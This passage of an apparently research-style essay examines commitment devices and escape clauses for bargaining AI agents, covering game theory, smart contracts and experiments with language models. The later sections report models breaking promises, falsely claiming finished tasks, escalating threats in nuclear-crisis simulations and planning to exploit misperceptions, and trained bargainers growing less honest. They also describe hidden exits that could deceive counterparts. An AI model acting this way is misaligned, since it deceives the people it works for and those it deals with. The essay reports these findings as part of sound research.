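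Alice might refuse and hold out for more. Bob would rather pay anything below 20 than swerve, so she could ask for nearly 30 in total. If she turns down an offer just before her deadline, Bob may have no time to make another, and they would then lose the gain from a deal. The protocol's designer suggests a cut-off time for offers, so both sides know which offer is the last.

### Would anyone agree to wait?

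A critic of the protocol objected that a driver who is ahead will prefer to make an irrevocable commitment somewhere else, and that Bob could have swerved anyway. A defender replied that Alice keeps her advantage because her commitment becomes final before Bob's. The waiting period mainly helps Bob, who committed only because he hadn't heard of Alice's commitment. The critic considered this delay in communication a major departure from the usual game. But blind clashes happen only when there is such a delay, so a game with a delay is the right one to consider.

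The defense also assumes that Bob uses the platform. Suppose he sees Alice's provisional commitment after ten seconds and throws out a real steering wheel. Her commitment won't bind her for another 51 seconds, so she does best to withdraw it, and Bob wins. An agent that respects the waiting period is vulnerable to any opponent that can commit faster.

The designer calls adoption the hardest part of the proposal. Committing on the platform has to be easier or more credible than committing elsewhere, perhaps because everyone else already uses it. Members might also have to punish commitments made elsewhere, although each would prefer to leave that to others. Agents may be more willing to join before they know which of them the rules will favor.

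Another loophole is that an agent could drive straight even when it committed second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness that makes later opponents swerve. Making all agents anonymous would prevent this, but it would also destroy good reputations. If the platform erased only the identities of ruthless agents, others would suspect every newcomer. An agent could also announce its decision and have a reliable proxy seal it, using a random number that only the proxy knows. Others would believe the announcement but could not prove that they knew the sealed decision, so they could not cancel the commitment.

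The platform's operators may cheat too. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how operators who order blockchain transactions can see other people's transactions first and insert their own ahead of them. Sealing hides Alice's final decision, but an operator could still take a bribe to record Bob's commitment before hers. Sun and colleagues also expect agents to flood networks so that rivals' commitments don't get through. Under Boomerang, the platform rejects a commitment if the agent doesn't supply a matching decision, so an opponent that blocked Alice's messages at the right moment could trigger her exit.

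### Commitments that harden gradually

Under Boomerang, an agent can change its mind without penalty until the deadline, but not afterwards. *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) studies commitments that become binding gradually. Players announce in advance what they will do on a fixed date and can change their announcements as often as they like, but the penalty for a change grows as the date approaches.

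In their example, a new market is about to open. A company already in the business decides whether to fight for the market, and a rival decides whether to enter. Each cell gives the company's payoff and then the rival's:

| | Rival enters | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Company fights | 2 and −10 | 10 and 0 |
| Company doesn't fight | 5 and 3 | 12 and 0 |

Changing an announcement at time *t* costs *t*. If the rival enters, the company can drive it out by announcing a fight. This raises the company's payoff from 5 to 10, so it is worth doing until time 5. The rival would gain only 3 by entering unopposed, so it won't decide to enter after time 3. If it enters earlier, the company still has time to respond. The rival therefore stays out from the start, and the company gets 12 without fighting.

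The same reasoning applies to Chicken. Suppose a crash would give Alice −90 and Bob −100, and both have announced that they will drive straight. Alice would pay up to 70 to change to swerving, and Bob would pay up to 80. Once the price passes 70, only Bob would still pay it, so he would be the one to swerve. He foresees this, so he announces at the start, when it costs him nothing, that he will swerve.

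The two drivers avoid a crash, and neither gains by announcing first. Caruana and Einav prove that in almost all games with two players and two actions, the order and timing of moves don't affect the outcome if both players can revise often enough, so neither has a reason to hurry. The exceptions include perfectly symmetrical games, in which both players get stuck at the same moment, and many games with three or more players.

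In the earlier example with a fixed exit price, the agents had to choose at the same moment. Here each one sees the other's announcement and can work out who will be stuck first, provided it knows how much the other would lose in a crash. The agent with less to gain from yielding has the advantage, so agents have a reason to make crashes less harmful to themselves, or to pretend that they are.

*Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2013) considers players who get chances to revise their choices at random moments until a deadline, when their latest choices take effect. Stock exchanges such as Nasdaq and Euronext have a similar period before opening, when traders can post and withdraw orders. In games like Chicken, this kind of revision also almost always leads to a single outcome. If the payoffs are symmetrical, the player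 who gets fewer chances to revise wins.

Suppose Alice and Bob have the payoffs from the Boomerang example, and Alice gets a chance to revise about once a minute while Bob gets one about twice a minute. By the paper's formula, Alice can risk driving straight until about 32 seconds before the deadline, but Bob can risk it only until about 44 seconds before. Because she is less likely to get another chance to swerve, Bob can't count on her to back down, so he swerves as soon as he can.

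Each of these systems gives the agents something to compete over. Boomerang rewards the agent that commits first, rising prices reward the one with less to lose, and random revisions reward the one that responds more slowly. Competing to be slow may do less harm than competing to be first, because a slow agent can still think before the deadline, though it may also be too slow to correct a mistake.

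Calcagno and colleagues add that the revision period has no effect if players can't see each other's provisional choices. The outside system therefore has to publish provisional commitments, even if it seals the final decisions.

A revision period may also help agents cooperate. *Revision Games* (Kamada and Kandori, 2020) shows that players who watch each other's revisions until a deadline can cooperate even though they play the game only once. Calcagno and colleagues get different results, which they attribute to their model having finitely many available actions while Kamada and Kandori's has infinitely many. The number of actions could matter for bargaining over shares, where an agent can answer a slightly larger demand with a slightly larger one of its own.

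### Exits that the opponent can't see

An opponent also has to know that an agent has no undeclared exits. Suppose an agent demands 60 out of 100 and says that it can't back down. The opponent can settle for 40, or it can lock in a demand for 99 and bet that the agent has an undeclared exit and will take the remaining 1. The bet is worthwhile if the opponent thinks the chance of an undeclared exit is above about 40 percent.

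The threat fails if the other side even suspects that the agent has an exit. If the agent in fact has none, both sides lose everything, so an agent that can't prove it is firm may do worse than one that never tried to be firm.

Some exits lie outside the agent's code. An agent may be unable to accept less than 60, but its owner could shut it down and send another that accepts 40. An opponent that expects this will wait for the replacement. The owner would have to prove that no replacement is coming, which is hard when anyone can create new agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems for identifying agents in open environments are largely immature, and that one agent could register under many identities. Schlegel and Sun note a similar problem with agents that promise to forget something, since they could keep a hidden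 copy.

A helper can also cancel the penalty for using an exit. Suppose an agent puts up a deposit of 60 that it will lose if it accepts a smaller share than it demanded. If a helper has secretly agreed to refund it, the agent can back down for free. An opponent that suspects such a deal has no reason to take the deposit seriously.

One way to deal with replacements is to bind whatever the two sides are bargaining over, instead of binding the agent. The owner could give an outside system sole authority to sign a deal, with instructions to sign only for a share of 60 or more unless the escape clause applies. The same terms would then apply whichever agent negotiated.

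### What the available tools can prove

Several tools can show an opponent part of what it needs to know:

| Tool | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published code | How a program would respond | Whether that program is the one running |
| Trusted hardware | Which program is running | Whether the owner has another agent elsewhere |
| A small sub-agent that does the negotiating | How the sub-agent will behave, because outsiders can check all of its code | Whether the main agent can overrule or bypass it |
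| Escrow | That the assets it holds will move only under the stated conditions | What the owner does with other assets |
| A smart contract with a delay | That nobody can use the exit before a set time | Whether someone has promised to cover the losses |

Reading an opponent's code has drawbacks even when the code is genuine. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that early schemes for cooperating by reading code were brittle because they required programs to match exactly. It also cites work showing that being able to simulate others can leave agents worse off by making new threats possible.

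Cryptography can prove that a particular model produced a particular output. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that such proofs worked for models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but added 10 to 20 times the model's normal running time. Most systems instead watched for cheating and punished it. That works badly if an agent can gain more from cheating once than it loses to the penalty. Sun and colleagues mention an exploit of this kind that caused a $20 million loss.

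*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes running the agent inside a closed environment called the Airlock, whose software both parties check beforehand. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails, so no one has to understand the agent itself.

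In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. An outside system called the Airlock holds the agency's fee of 300 euros. It pays the agency once the agent proves that it has booked the hotels and that the consulate has granted the visa, and it refunds the family if the consulate refuses or 30 days pass. This prevents the family from withholding an earned fee and the agency from collecting early. The refund works like an escape clause that the Airlock carries out without either side's approval.

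Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's limits hold even if the agent is malicious. The proof assumes that the environment isolates the agent and that the contract correctly describes what the agent's tools do in the world. So far, the construction covers one agent under one contract.

An agent that demands 60 could use the same setup by placing its owner's signing authority in the Airlock. The opponent could then verify that this authority has no second exit, but not that the owner has no other way to concede, such as accepting 60 in public and secretly handing back 20 later. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that such a system could make threats more credible, and suggest requiring additional approval for some contracts.

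### Undoing a smart contract

A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out an agreement automatically. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that AI agents need such contracts because nobody can take an agent to court. One agent deposits a payment, and the contract releases the payment when the other agent proves it has done the work.

The same automation causes trouble when the parties want to stop. A court can cancel an ordinary contract by refusing to enforce it, but a smart contract would keep running. Marino and Juels (2016), in *Setting Standards for Altering and Undoing Smart Contracts*, set out what a proper exit should do in three situations:

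- If one party has the right to terminate, only that party can use the exit, and only after meeting any conditions, such as paying a fee.
- If the parties agree to cancel, the exit requires everyone's consent.
- If a court cancels the contract, only that court can use the exit.

In each case, the contract must stop running and pay for any work already done.

Requiring the other party's consent to an exit works for promises but not for threats, because the target of a threat would always agree to cancel it. Exit from a contract that contains a threat must instead depend on a court or on a condition that neither side can fake.

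Marino and Juels also wrote sample code for Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. In one method, an authorized party can flip a switch only once, and the contract's other functions can no longer run after that. In another, the main contract looks up a term in a second contract, and the parties can change the term later by pointing the main contract to a different one.

The second method could conceal an exit. An opponent that read only the main contract would see unchangeable code, even though the terms could change at any time. The opponent would also have to check who controls the link between the two contracts. In the sample code, one party suggests a change and the other approves it, but an agent making a threat could keep both powers for itself.

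An exit can also include a delay. The earlier calculation showed that a penalty on the agent alone can't both protect its demand for 60 percent of the pie and leave it a usable way out of a clash. A delay can do both because the opponent loses too. Suppose the agent can back down only after a delay that wastes 60 percent of the pie. An opponent that locks in 99 percent would get just under 40 percent of the original pie, so it does better by accepting 40 percent immediately. If the opponent has instead blindly locked in 60 percent, the agent can wait and get 16 percent while the opponent gets 24, whereas both would get nothing without an exit.

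In general, the delay has to destroy *D* percent of the pie to protect a demand for *D* percent. This works only if waiting hurts the opponent as much as the agent expects. A patient opponent that would lose only a tenth of its share to the delay could lock in a demand for 99 percent and still keep about 89 percent.

The contract must also enforce the delay reliably. Functions in an Ethereum contract can't start by themselves, so someone has to send a message to activate the exit when the delay is over. An opponent that could block this message could prevent the exit entirely.

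### Leaving room to correct a mistake

The better a system enforces commitments, the more damage a badly written commitment can do. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. An agent could obey every clause and still arrange a useless trip. Marino and Juels think mistakes may be more common in smart contracts than in ordinary ones because few people feel confident reading code. One party may misunderstand what the contract does while the other knows.

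An agent that committed in haste may have made a mistake in the commitment itself. Kokotajlo's two AIs each wrote down exactly the standard of fairness it intended, so checking that they had kept to those standards would not have prevented their war. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using other AI agents to explain a draft contract in plain language and search for outcomes that would satisfy it but that nobody wants. A compulsory waiting period would give these agents time to do this before the commitment became binding.

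Some mistakes will come to light only later, so an agent might let an outside court lower its demand from 60 to 50 if the commitment turns out to rest on an error. If applying to the court is free and an opponent can still settle for 40 after a refusal, opponents will try to fool the court whenever they have any chance of success. But suppose a dishonest application succeeds one time in five and an honest one succeeds nine times in ten. The dishonest opponent gains 2 on average and the honest one gains 9, so a fee of 3 would deter only the dishonest one. The court can therefore make some mistakes, as long as honest applications succeed much more often than dishonest ones.

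Replacing an agent is the simplest way to correct its mistakes, but its threats are hard to believe if the owner can replace it at any time. The owner could give that power to the court instead, so that opponents could no longer expect to get a replacement just by holding out. But the court would have to be willing to refuse a replacement even when an opponent had locked in a demand for 60 and could prove that refusing would destroy the whole pie. A court that always tried to save the pie would give opponents a reason to lock themselves in before applying.

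## What do today's AI agents do with commitments and exits?

An outside system can enforce only the terms that agents give it, so it matters what AI agents write into their commitments and whether they would use an exit. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 partly answer these questions. In some, researchers train agents from scratch on one game, which shows what behavior the game's incentives produce after long practice. In others, they prompt a general-purpose language model to play a part, which shows how it tends to behave in a game it has not practiced.

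### Agents trained to commit

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* trained agents on games in which they could make binding commitments. In each round, every agent proposes its next action, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all agents commit, the environment enforces the plan. If any agent declines, each agent chooses its action freely.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side gains by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. Without a joint commitment, they defected. They also learned not to commit when the other side proposed to defect, so a stubborn opponent could not exploit them.

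In a harder game, one agent can gain 2 in a round only if the other loses 1, and both get nothing if neither gives way. A deal covering a single round therefore can't benefit both. When agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which earns each an average of half a point per round. An unrestricted exit would ruin this deal, because the agent that gained 2 in the first round could leave before its turn to lose 1.

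These agents could not start a commitment race, because nobody was bound until everyone agreed. They could refuse a plan but could not withdraw after agreeing to it, so the experiments don't test escape clauses either. One version of the training penalized proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained language models to bargain for their own gains alone, and the models became tougher and less honest. When both sides trained together, they reached an aggressive outcome that favored the seller and left the two sides with less in total than untrained models got. These results did not require binding commitments, but they suggest that developers who train agents for bargaining profit may also be training them to make the large demands that cause clashes.

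### Promises in words

A language model can announce a commitment that nothing binds it to keep. *Empty Commitments* measured how often models promise things they have no means of doing, such as reminding a user to pay the rent tomorrow when the software won't run again until the user writes. Given 293 requests of this kind and no tools, four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters either made an impossible promise or falsely reported that they had already done the job in 45.9 percent of their responses. The automatic checker was sometimes too strict, but the failure rate is still at least 31.5 percent after allowing for that. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4 percent, although it also judged the answers.

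The study's definition of a commitment includes a release condition (ρ in the earlier six-part list), but the tests never vary it. Each test covers a single turn, so nothing can happen after the promise to release the agent from it. The tests measure only whether the agent could do what it promised and whether it took the step needed to make that happen.

When the open-weight models had a scheduling tool, they failed to call it for 7.6 percent of the promises that needed it, excluding replies that were actually requests for details. Telling the models what their software could do cut failures to 25 percent when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had the scheduler. A bargaining agent might likewise say that it can't accept less than 60 when it hasn't locked anything in.

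Models also break promises that they could keep. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents formed a private plan, made a public promise and then acted, over ten rounds. The table shows how often they broke their promises when every player was the same model:

| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Going to a bar that may be overcrowded | 49% | 37% | 99% |
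| Using a shared resource | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Waiting for someone else to volunteer | 29% | 62% | 66% |

The volunteering game is the closest to Chicken, since each player wants another to give way and all of them lose if nobody does. Llama was by far the most reliable in one game and the least reliable in the other three, so an agent's record in one setting is weak evidence of whether it will keep its promises in another. Agents sometimes became more reliable with practice within a game. In a public goods game, GPT broke its promise 97 percent of the time in the first round and 5 percent in the last, but a commitment race may have only one round.

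### Who can release an agent

The closest existing test of an exit is *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers simulated a workplace chat in which an assistant promises a colleague, Alice, to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. Someone then cancels the request. The cancellation releases the assistant from its promise only if it comes from Alice, someone she has named or someone the operator's policy authorizes. The researchers ran six models through 1,440 episodes and reported results for 1,080 of them.

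Small models tended to miss valid releases. Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the promise in 69 percent of runs after Alice herself had canceled it, often after acknowledging her message. The larger Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol never did this, but they dropped the promise in 89 and 83 percent of runs, respectively, when a colleague with no authority to cancel it told them to. Some of those drops were probably due to forgetting, because they also dropped 31 and 17 percent of promises that nobody had canceled.

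In half the episodes, the operator's instructions specified who could cancel a request. This rule resembles an escape clause because it sets the conditions for release before the agent makes its promise. It cut GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of wrongful release from 28 percent to 1 percent. But it made GPT-6 Luna worse at recognizing a genuine release. Luna carried out properly canceled promises 49 percent of the time with the rule and 21 percent without it. When the model also kept a written record of its commitments, the share of episodes it handled correctly rose from 49 to 83 percent.

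The models also often failed to check facts that might release them from a promise. When a colleague claimed that the promised action was impossible, GPT-6.1 Sol checked in 65 percent of runs, Qwen3.8-27B in 56 percent and the other four in at most 35 percent. An opponent could easily mislead such an agent. However, Wei and colleagues studied only promises, which recipients normally want kept. An agent that had made a threat might be more careful about dropping it if the target were the one asking.

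### Threats, pressure and concessions

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put language models in charge of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and decided what they would actually do without seeing the other's choice. They had many options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

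The models could choose from eight concessions, starting with a minimal one, but none ever did, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 percent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to back them up. It lost all four of its matches against other models in games without a deadline. In its private reasoning, Claude cited GPT-5.2's earlier retreats as grounds for pressing on. Critics of escape clauses fear that opponents will respond this way, although GPT-5.2's opponents were responding to its record and not to a written exit.

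The pattern reversed in games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight deadline games against the other models, partly because they still predicted that it would hold back. These games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

The simulation included accidents, in which a model's action came out harsher than it had chosen and the reason was visible only to that model. An exit for accidents, like the inspector's finding in the example of retaliation, could have helped. But some models treated the misunderstanding as an advantage. After one accident, Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it was more willing to take risks than it was. An agent that benefits from looking reckless may have a reason not to prove that its action was an accident.

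Payne's models could abandon any threat at any time, so the games can't show whether they would make an irrevocable one. The models were also playing leaders with assigned personalities, in scenarios that sometimes stressed the dangers of backing down, and stronger models have since replaced all three. Even so, their unused concessions are a warning about designs that let the agent decide whether to take its exit, because it may not take it even to avoid a disaster.

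Language models don't always bargain so stubbornly. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents based on GPT-4o, an older model, tended to make conciliatory offers to win acceptance, and warned that this invites exploitation. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large competition among negotiating agents in which warmth was crucial to success, while dominance helped agents claim more of the value in the deals they reached. How an agent bargains seems to depend heavily on its role and prompt.

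There is better evidence that early and late demands carry special weight. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that opening offers shaped the final agreements between language models more than the two sides' real priorities did. An agent facing such opponents has reason to demand a lot early even if it can't bind itself.

The last offer in a negotiation works like a commitment, because the other side can only accept or reject it. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) ran talks of up to six messages between copies of the same model. With full information, 17 of 30 negotiations reached a final offer, and in 13 of those 17 the agent making it asked for more than it had before. In another case, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller got nothing because it rejected a final price that would have earned it 3.6, although no commitment had forced it to refuse.

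### Agents that write programs and contracts

Agents can bind themselves more firmly by submitting a program that plays for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write programs that read the opponent's program before acting. Some of these programs adapt to what they read, so they are in effect conditional commitments. But the game is set up for conditional strategies, so the results are little evidence of whether models would add an exit unprompted.

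Reading an opponent's code has worked badly in the past. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which this analysis was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. It proposes a game in which players write conditional clauses and a neutral program carries them out. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) avoids the problem by proving what happens when any two programs from a fixed set of eight play each other. Designers could use the same method to check an escape clause, but only against opponents they had thought to list.

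Contracts are a more promising place to look for exits that nobody requested. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) had language models negotiate their own contracts in a bargaining task, using forms that ranged from formal code to ordinary language. The models did poorly at the task when the two sides' positions were unequal. *CoopEval* (2026) also asks each agent to design a contract and propose it to the others. Researchers could search the contracts from both projects for release conditions and check whether agents add them more often when mistakes would have worse consequences.

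### Testing models for rash commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test directly whether models commit too hastily. In its April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni proposes looking for cases in which a model recommends or makes an irreversible commitment, even at the user's request, without considering safer alternatives, especially safe Pareto improvements. The tests would also cover cases in which a model makes a high-stakes decision without looking for relevant information when it has the time and tools to do so.

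They would start with ordinary chats, move on to negotiations between agents that can delegate to subagents, and end with complex simulations, including Payne's nuclear crises. The Center also wants to know whether giving a model reading material on the subject improves its choices. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts and isn't sure that findings about current models will apply to later ones. Discouraging hasty commitments could also delay useful ones.

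Progress on evaluations has been slow. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the group had posted a brief report on its first evaluations but had very limited capacity for the work. The update gives no failure rates. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), where SPI stands for safe Pareto improvement, describes how to run the tests and what should count as an unambiguous failure.

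*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests one safeguard by comparing four ways of giving a language model a surrogate goal. Each scenario pairs an ordinary threat with a threat against the surrogate goal that would be equally costly to carry out, to see whether the model reacts to both the same way. Further scenarios check that the model doesn't pursue the surrogate goal when there is no threat. A similar check would suit escape clauses, since an agent with a clause should behave like a firmly committed one in every case the clause doesn't cover.

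### What deployed agents could add

Agents already working for companies would provide a third kind of evidence, with real money at stake. A company can bind its purchasing agent by setting a maximum price or limiting the number of offers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tests experimentally how a firm's choice of model capability, provider and instructions affects the result when it delegates bargaining. Records from real negotiations could show whether suppliers push harder once they learn that a manager can override the agent's limit. But a price limit binds only the agent, and the company can change it the next day.

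None of this evidence settles how agents will behave once they can make binding commitments. A prompted model that breaks its promises might keep them if software enforced them, but it might also make fewer promises. Trained agents give better evidence about incentives if their training game includes the kind of commitment in question. So far, training games have mostly offered commitments that need everyone's consent.

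### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare the same AI agents bargaining with and without escape clauses, but most of the parts for one exist. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a demand game over 100 tokens and two versions of Chicken, one with a heavier penalty for crashing. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) collects messages from both agents and reveals them together, which would reproduce a blind clash if the messages were binding. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tells models that their counterpart has signed a legally binding contract, and researchers could add an exit to that contract.

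The experiment would add a stage to the demand game in which either agent can lock in a demand early, with a server enforcing the lock and revealing it after a delay. Researchers would then vary three things:

| What varies | Versions to compare |
|---|---|
| The clause | None; one that the researchers attach; one that the agent may include or leave out |
| The trigger | A clash of demands; an earlier commitment by the other side; payment of a deposit; a new consideration that the agent judges for itself |
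| Visibility | The opponent sees nothing; it learns that a clause exists; it reads the whole clause |

The server has to enforce the commitments because models forget promises and drop them when bystanders tell them to. For the same reason, researchers need a strict definition of a broken commitment. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) doesn't count a commitment as broken if the agent publicly revises or retracts it before acting. That definition is too lenient for studying escape clauses, because an agent should count as using the exit only when the original clause allows the release.

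The first measurement is how early agents commit. In the earlier worked example, a clause that splits the pie after a blind clash never makes agents commit later, and sometimes makes them commit earlier. If real agents committed later with such a clause, that would count against the model.

Next, the agents should choose their own demands, to test whether they ask for more when a clash is less damaging. If opponents that can read a clash clause lock in demands above 40 more often than opponents that can't, they are exploiting the clause. Some opponents should be simple programs locked into demanding 60, to test whether an agent with an exit takes the remaining 40 or refuses to give ground, as Payne's models did.

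To measure refusals to deal, researchers could let the opponent walk away with a guaranteed 30. An opponent that walks away when it could have settled for 40 gives up 10, so if opponents walked away more often from agents with escape clauses, that would show that the clause itself deters them. A separate game should test promises, in which a partner must spend 20 before the agent delivers something worth 50.

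The experiment would need many more games than Payne's 21. If two early agents lock in blindly half the time, the worked example predicts conflict in 8 percent of games without clauses and 2 percent with optional ones, and telling those rates apart takes about 200 games of each version. Researchers should also run it with both prompted models and agents trained on the game for a long time. Prompted models might include a clause because it sounds prudent, whereas trained agents could learn to leave it out and rely on the other side's, as the agents in the worked example sometimes do.
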